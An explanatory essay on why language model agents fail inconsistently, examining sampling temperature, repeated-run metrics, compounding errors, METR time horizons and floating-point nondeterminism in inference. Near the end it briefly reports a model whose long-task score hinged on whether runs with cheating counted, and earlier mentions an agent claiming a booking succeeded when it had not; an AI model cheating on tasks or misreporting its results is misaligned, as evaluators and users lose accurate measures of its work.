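# Is sampling randomness why language model agents are unreliable?

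## How an agent chooses its actions, and what unreliable means

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each action in a task, such as searching a database, editing a file, clicking a button or replying to a customer. An agent that completes a task on one attempt may fail at it an hour later, with the same model and the same instructions. People who build agents often attribute this to chance, because a language model usually picks its words at random from a weighted list. Whether that explanation is right depends on how the model picks words and on what "unreliable" means.

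### Picking the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

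p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The name comes from physics. As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, the same formula appears in the Boltzmann distribution, where temperature governs how random a system is.

Suppose an agent is about to name a file operation and only three tokens are possible: "read" with a score of 2, "edit" with 1 and "delete" with 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the middle column below. At T = 0.5, every score doubles first, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00.

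| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| edit | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| delete | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Sampling means drawing the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. At T = 1, the draw uses the distribution as the model learned it. Above 1, the distribution flattens, so low-ranked tokens come up more often (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In a four-token example in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the top token has about 64% of the probability. Greedy decoding always picks that token, while sampling picks a different one about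 36% of the time.

Changing the temperature never changes how the operations rank by probability. Lowering it helps if "read" is the right operation in the example, but if "edit" is right, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of choosing it from about one in four to about one in nine, and greedy decoding reduces it to zero.

Users cannot always set the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have no adjustable temperature. A stated temperature also does not prove that sampling took place. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7, and more than 99% of runs produced identical sequences of actions. Behaviour varied only after Mehta also set top_p, which limits sampling to the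 more probable tokens.

### The agent loop

A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then samples the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and samples the model again. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final message. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

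Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, plus what the model then wrote and what the tools returned. If two attempts at a task differ by one token early on, the agent can therefore open different files, see different contents and reach very different results. One complete attempt at a task is called a run, and its full record, including the model's text, its actions and the environment's responses, is called the trajectory.

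A run can fail even if the agent ends its trajectory by saying it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### The case for blaming sampling

Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, state the common view that language models are "inherently non-deterministic" and that the agents built on them therefore vary too. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, call it a natural hypothesis that randomness in token sampling or the environment causes the differences between runs, and then test it.

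There is a good argument for blaming sampling randomness. A long run may involve tens of thousands of draws. Each draw has some chance of picking a poor token, so the sampler eventually picks one, and the loop carries the effects into later steps. The agent completes the task on other occasions, so the model evidently has the ability, and the failed runs differ from the successful ones only in which tokens were drawn.

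Some evidence fits the idea that sampling makes agents unreliable. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents on shop returns and flight changes, with a second language model playing the customer. The databases, the rules and the customer's brief stayed the same from run to run, so the intended source of variation was the sampling of the two models' messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%.

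If sampling randomness is why agents are unreliable, there are simple remedies, such as lowering the temperature or running the agent several times and keeping the best result. But the argument shows only that sampling makes runs differ. To show that sampling makes them fail, we would have to remove it and see the failures go away. Removing it leaves one sequence of actions, which is good only if the model's top-ranked choices are good.

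### Doing the same thing and doing the right thing

The sampling explanation conflates whether an agent does the same thing each time with whether it does the right thing. Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished the two, calling a test reliable if it gives the same score when repeated, and valid if the score reflects what the test is meant to measure. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, applies this distinction to coding agents, which can be reliable in the psychologists' sense and still fail every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead define reliability as the probability that every repeated run succeeds. That is closer to what a user wants, and by that definition an agent can be unreliable even if it does the same thing every time.

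All four combinations occur in Mehta's two studies. In one, four models with three tools attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA, ten times per question. Each question requires facts from more than one passage. In the other, four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, with five runs per task. A run on these tasks counts as a success if the agent's patch passes the project's tests.

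- Same and right: on about two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at most two distinct sequences of actions in ten runs, and its most common answer was correct.
- Same and wrong: on 19 of the 50 coding tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed.
- Different and right: Claude fixed 27 of the coding tasks in all five runs, although its patches for a given task overlapped less than those of any other model. A bug usually has more than one good fix.
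- Different and wrong: on 19% of the HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3 Pro followed four or more distinct sequences of actions and its most common answer was wrong.

Mehta attributes GPT-5's repeated failures to misreading the bug the same way on each run, because the failed patches for a task were far more similar than patches for unrelated tasks (0.27 against 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is weak evidence, since any two patches for one bug are likely to touch the same code, and GPT-5's patches, good and bad, had an average similarity of 0.29 across all 50 tasks. The finding that GPT-5 failed five times out of five does not depend on how similar the patches were.

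The HotpotQA study also gives the size of each combination, as a percentage of questions:

| Model | Right, same steps | Right, different steps | Wrong, same steps | Wrong, different steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 61.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0 | 38.0 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

"Same" here means at most two distinct action sequences in ten runs and "different" means at least four, so the rows leave out questions with exactly three. More of the questions Llama got right were "different" than "same", while more of the questions Claude got wrong were "same" than "different". Some of the repeated errors come from the marking. The scoring program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", and Mehta estimates that about 30% of the repeated errors on the hardest questions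 are of this kind.

The four models were right more often on questions where they behaved consistently (82–87%) than on those where they did not (41–65%). Much of the gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions make agents both less consistent and more likely to be wrong. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association between consistency and correctness weakened for GPT-5 and Llama, stayed fairly strong for Gemini and vanished for Claude (a correlation of 0.01). Variation can therefore signal an error without causing it.

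How consistent an agent appears also depends on what one compares between runs. Rabanser and colleagues measured separately whether agents repeat the same outcome, the same mix of actions and the same order of actions. They found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. A change of order that doesn't affect the result is not a failure, though it makes an agent harder to audit. Evidence that sampling makes agents unreliable therefore has to include differences in outcome.

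### The candidate causes

Researchers have proposed at least six reasons why an agent fails at a task it has been set:

- Sampling: the random draw of tokens sends one run down a good path and another down a bad one.
- Numerical differences: a server's arithmetic can round differently from one request to the next, so that even greedy decoding does not always repeat itself.
- Changes in the environment: the machine, the tools or the web pages differ between runs, and in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) a change in computing resources alone moved one model's score by 6 percentage points.
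- Unclear instructions: the task allows several readings and the grader accepts only one, as when a task asks for a script without naming the location where the tests will look for it.
- Systematic error: the model gets the task wrong in the same way on every run, because the mistake lies in what it learned.
- Wrong goals: the agent competently pursues an aim that its training or its instructions got wrong.

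The first three causes do not correspond exactly to variation, or the rest to repeated failure. Anthropic describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. On a machine with little memory, the installation crashes before the agent has written any of its solution. A model that always starts this way will always fail on that machine, because its approach needs more memory than the machine has.

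Causes of unreliability also combine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that when an instruction is vague, an agent may follow a different reasonable strategy on each run, only some of which satisfy the grader. Sampling then determines which interpretation the agent follows, but this affects the result because the instruction is vague. Greedy decoding might make the runs agree, possibly on the wrong interpretation, while a clearer instruction would make them more likely to agree on the right one. To assess a possible cause, it is therefore useful to ask how removing it alone changes the failures.

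### One success rate, two agents

Three measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. Each measure is an average over tasks. For a single task with success probability p and independent runs, the three values are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). Pass@k suits work where a test can pick out the one good attempt, while pass^k suits work where every attempt counts, such as refunding customers.

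Imaginary agent A succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task. Imaginary agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the other 30%. For A, pass^5 is 0.7^5, or 0.17, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.3^5, or 0.998. For B, both are 0.70, because repeating a task never changes the result.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass^5 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.998 | 0.70 |

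A success rate of 0.70 could describe either A or B. A user should try again after a failure with A, because each outcome is due to chance, but trying again with B wastes money because the outcome depends on the task.

Agents A and B are the two extremes for a fixed average success rate. The fifth power is a convex function, so pass^5 is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, as they are for A, and highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, as B does. Any agent with a pass@1 of 0.70 therefore has a pass^5 between 0.17 and 0.70, and a pass@5 between 0.70 and 0.998. Anthropic writes that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That is true of agent A, but for agent B both stay at 70% for any number of attempts.

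A pure consistency score does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the same two agents, A scores 0.16 and B scores 1, although B fails at three tasks in ten.

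Running each task once does not distinguish agent A from agent B. Most researchers do only one run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). On a benchmark of 100 tasks, both agents would pass about 70. If the whole benchmark were repeated, B would pass exactly 70 each time, while A's score would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The paper also reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used.

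Both measures are easy to estimate from several runs. If c of n runs at a task succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, then the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Three successes in five runs give a pass^2 of 3/10 and a pass@2 of 9/10. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates on average. They also warn against averaging success rates over tasks before applying the formula. For agent B, that would give a pass^5 of 0.17, which is agent A's value.

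Real agents fall between the extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, a scaffold for operating a desktop computer, with GPT-5 ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. So it failed every run on roughly 22% of tasks and had mixed results on about 42%.

The coding results are closer to B. Claude's patches passed the tests in 65% of runs. If its chance of success had been 65% on every task, Claude would have fixed about 6 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, but it fixed 27. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of runs. With the same chance on every task, it would have failed all five runs on about 3 tasks, but it did so on 19. Mehta writes that for almost every task either all five runs succeed or none do, but this overstates GPT-5's consistency. Its 111 successful runs were spread over 31 tasks, so at least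 11 of those tasks had mixed results.

These figures narrow the possible explanations but don't identify the cause. A pattern like A's shows that something differs between runs, but not whether the difference comes from sampling, rounding or the environment. A pattern like B's rules out luck as the reason for the failures, even if the agent samples at a high temperature and words everything differently each time. The fault may still not lie with the agent. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task itself is most likely broken.

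## Do small errors add up over a long task?

Even a tiny chance of error per token may make failure almost certain over a run of tens of thousands of tokens. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has used this idea to argue that today's language models are "doomed" to be unreliable. If LeCun is right, agents fail at long tasks for a mathematical reason, and changing the temperature setting will not help.

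### LeCun's argument

The argument concerns autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time and add each token to the text from which they produce the next. LeCun set it out in a social media thread, which a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces. Picture all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with correct answers on some of the branches. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the correct part of the tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

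P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If one token in a thousand goes wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.37. At 10,000 tokens the probability is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate per token, but holds that only models that are fluent without being autoregressive could eliminate the problem. In a later seminar at New York University, he said that language models "are not controllable", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

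The same formula gives the error rate an agent needs for a task of a given length. When e is small, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−en), so an agent succeeds half the time if e is about 0.69/n. To succeed as often on a task ten times as long, it needs an error rate ten times lower. That may be hard to achieve, but the required error rate falls in inverse proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially, so the formula doesn't make any particular length impossible.

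The formula also applies without sampling, because a greedy decoder makes mistakes too and e can be its error rate. If a greedy decoder and a sampler both have an e of 0.001, each gets about 370 of 1,000 different 1,000-token tasks right. Repeating the tasks could distinguish the two, as with agents A and B. But success falls with task length in the same way for both, so the decline is not evidence that sampling causes the failures.

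### Errors that are neither equal nor independent

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If we set repair aside for now, a more general formula holds for any pattern of errors:

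P(correct) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

Here h_t is the chance that token t is wrong, given that every earlier token was right. LeCun's formula is the special case where h_t is the same for every token.

For an answer of fixed length, it makes little difference whether the risk of error is spread evenly across tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten hard decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other 990 tokens carry no risk. The answer is correct with probability 0.95^10, or 0.60. Spreading the same risk evenly, at 0.0005 per token, gives 0.61. But if the model then writes another 9,000 tokens of routine code, the true probability stays at 0.60, while applying the even rate to all 10,000 tokens gives 0.007. The chance of success depends on how many hard decisions a task contains, and that number need not grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

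Errors may also cluster on certain tasks. Suppose e is 0 on half of all tasks and 0.002 on the other half, so the average is still 0.001. The success rate at 1,000 tokens is then 0.57 rather than 0.37. At 10,000 tokens it is 0.50, because the model still completes all of the easy half and almost none of the rest. Applying the formula to the average e would give a success rate near 0 at that length.

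### What repair changes

The assumption that matters most is that errors are never repaired. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the tests, read the error message and fix the line. A simple model has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off with probability 0.01, and an agent that is off track gets back on with probability 0.20. If p is the chance of being on track now, the chance after the next step is

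0.99p + 0.20(1 − p)

The share of agents on track, p, settles when as many agents leave the track as return to it at each step. Then 0.01p = 0.20(1 − p), so p = 0.20/0.21, or about 0.95. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 0.37, and it keeps falling towards zero. The table shows how the result depends on the chance of repair, with the chance of error held at 1% per step.

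| Chance of repair per step | On track after 100 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With even a modest chance of repairing errors, an agent's chance of being on track levels off instead of declining exponentially. But some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending an email to the wrong person or submitting work before noticing a mistake. These permanent errors bring back the exponential decline, at a rate set by them alone. If one error in twenty is permanent and the other nineteen are repairable at 20% per step, the chance of being on track is 0.91 after 100 steps and 0.59 after 1,000.

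LeCun could reply that e was always meant to count only permanent errors, since a token the model can still recover from hasn't left the tree of correct answers. That makes the argument harder to refute, but it also makes e much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, so nobody can estimate it by counting those mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, similarly accepts the algebra but leaves open whether errors in real systems, especially systems that check their own output, are independent and unrecoverable.

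There is some direct evidence that agents repair mistakes and have got better at it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the later model adapted to its mistakes far more often. This was a qualitative reading of a small sample, so it doesn't provide a repair rate for the model above.

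### Errors that lead to more errors

One error can also make later errors more likely. A fuller version of LeCun's argument says this happens because, after a mistake, the text no longer resembles the model's training data, so the model has seen few examples of how to continue it. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that a long generated text may become unlike the training data but denies that it must therefore become incoherent or false. Models often continue unfamiliar text sensibly, and how often they do so after a mistake has to be measured.

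In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. Models that could do the individual steps still failed when the task got longer. They also made more mistakes when the context already contained their own earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The length of the context didn't fully explain this, and larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reasoned at length before answering were less affected and could carry out many more steps in a single turn.

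Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely only after the first one, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices with a 1% error rate, which rises to 5% after its first mistake. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.37 with or without the rise, but the expected number of wrong invoices goes from 1 to about 2.5. On a task where the agent could have recovered from its first mistake, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely, as in the lower-repair rows of the table.

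Lowering the temperature doesn't directly address this problem, because a greedy decoder also conditions on its own earlier mistakes. Removing faulty work from the context, or having the model reason before it acts, addresses the cause more directly.

Sinha and colleagues also draw an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability a and errors are never corrected, an agent has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(a) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long.

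### Do agents have a half-life?

In METR's tests, agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measured each task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. They fitted a curve that predicts each agent's success rate from task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

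Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of LeCun's formula fits these data, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, provided it hasn't failed already. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive sample and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. With half-life h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

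S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must complete every one to succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They completed about half the tasks at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length.

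The half-life model's prediction for the 80% horizon turned out too high, meaning that agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than it predicts. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For models in general, Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with the 44 minutes that a constant hazard would give.

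In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task.

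That conclusion doesn't follow from a curve of this kind, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 8 hours, and the hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate is then 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks, so 42% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour and only 23% of the rest in the second. The hazard appears to fall because most surviving attempts are at easy tasks. Ord's original paper mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are often compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard inside each task.

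Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally demanding two-hour task, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the single-run success rate at two hours. If the hazard falls during a task, two fresh starts are riskier than one two-hour run, and a single run has to be longer than two hours to have the same chance of success. If the hazard rises, that length is less than two hours. In general, the chance of two successes at length t equals S(2^(1/k) × t).

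Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. For the strongest models, the median estimate of the matching length was about 1.3 hours in the earlier release and 1.4 hours in the later one. No model's confidence interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the earlier release, the interval indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the later release, this held for three of the five strongest models with enough data for that comparison. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, it held for none of the ten strongest models.

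Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard. But Zhao points out another explanation, that as tasks take people longer, they get harder for agents faster than the human time suggests. Both explanations predict the same data, and telling them apart would need repeated runs on longer and shorter versions of the same task. The estimates also assume that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and enough remaining correlation between runs would overturn the finding.

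Whether GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of around two hours depended mostly on the task rather than on luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every task in this range had a 50% chance of success and the runs were independent, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agreed on about two thirds.

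Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and let the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. If each minute of work added the same risk, a fifteenfold increase in length would have made a large difference. However, the time a person needs is only a rough measure of how many steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people, often writing in one go what a person builds up gradually.

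### Where time horizons stand now

METR's horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks in the test were still too hard for the model, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

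A working week is roughly forty times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes. The comparison is approximate, because the tasks have changed and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is far less than the growth. On the half-life reading, the risk of failure per minute of human work has fallen by a factor of about forty in less than two years, in models that are still autoregressive. In practice, LeCun's concession that training can reduce e has mattered more than the claim that e can't reach zero.

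High reliability is still much harder to reach. METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about 7 to 10 hours at 80%. There is no good estimate of the 99% horizon, because Ord notes that the Weibull curve makes it one twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

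At these lengths, the score can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating, which is not an accumulation of small errors in LeCun's sense. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

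The kind of work also makes a large difference. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam's extrapolation relies on a separate index of model ability, which adds uncertainty, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

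OpenAI's figures also vary by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. LeCun's formula would need a different e for each kind of work to fit results like these, and the reasons e differs would then be most of the explanation.

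## Why the same prompt gives different answers at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling and should produce the same text each time. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent ChatGPT 829 programming problems five times each. Setting the temperature to zero made the five programs for each problem more alike but did not guarantee that they were identical.

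Turning sampling off doesn't remove all variation between runs. The remaining differences come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which may be why a run fails at temperature zero after an earlier run succeeded.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are always equal in exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

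Even a short sum can give many different results, depending on the order in which the numbers are added. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms and feeds the results into further sums.

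The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers that BF16 can represent are 0.125 apart. In the 32-bit format FP32, they are 65,536 times closer together.

### The usual explanation and what is wrong with it

A computer that always added numbers in the same order would always make the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't explain why the output varies. The usual explanation for the changing order involves the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, which divide each calculation among many cores working at the same time. If a GPU added the cores' results in order of arrival, the total would depend on which core finished first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this explanation, in which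 the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order.

He quotes that passage and argues that it misses the main cause. When a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was bitwise identical, although the calculation used floating point and many cores. Adding results in the order they arrive requires an atomic add instruction, which a model normally doesn't use when generating text. Programmers can avoid it with little loss of speed. There are often enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. When there aren't, each core can add a fixed share of the terms, and a final step combines these partial sums in a set order. A server that processes exactly the same requests together therefore returns exactly the same outputs, but users control only their own requests, not the others processed with them.

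Cankaya (2026) checked this independently in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, using unmodified versions of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and of the Transformers library. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, the software, the number format, the way the model was split across GPUs and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. This held even between two cloud providers' machines with the same type of GPU. The number of other requests processed at the same time affected the output, but their content never did.

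There are exceptions. Cankaya found one routine for models with compressed integer weights that does use atomic adds, and its results varied from run to run. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues found in *BlockLock* (2026) that the default attention routine on Nvidia's H100 GPU could produce different texts even when it processed one request at a time. Disabling that routine made the runs identical. They did not establish what happened inside it, so the order in which cores finished may have played a part.

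### How other people's requests change an answer

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because a GPU can process several requests at once in little more time than it takes to process one. The batch size rises and falls with the number of people using the server.

With a large batch, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums, adding the terms in turn. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals. In the three-digit example, one core adding 1,000, 4 and 4 in turn gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 while another adds the two 4s, the total is 1,010. The result for one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is, although no information passes between requests.

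Most of these differences have no visible effect, because greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest score. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. The ratio of the two probabilities went from 1.13 to 1.00, which by the softmax formula means the gap between the two scores changed by about 0.125. For scores between 16 and 32, that is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values. In the H100 runs that Qi and colleagues examined, a score moved by the same amount, from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens.

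The model then continues from whichever token it wrote. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server with a changing batch size, generating 512 tokens each time. The two outputs typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but for most requests the second mismatch came almost immediately after the first.

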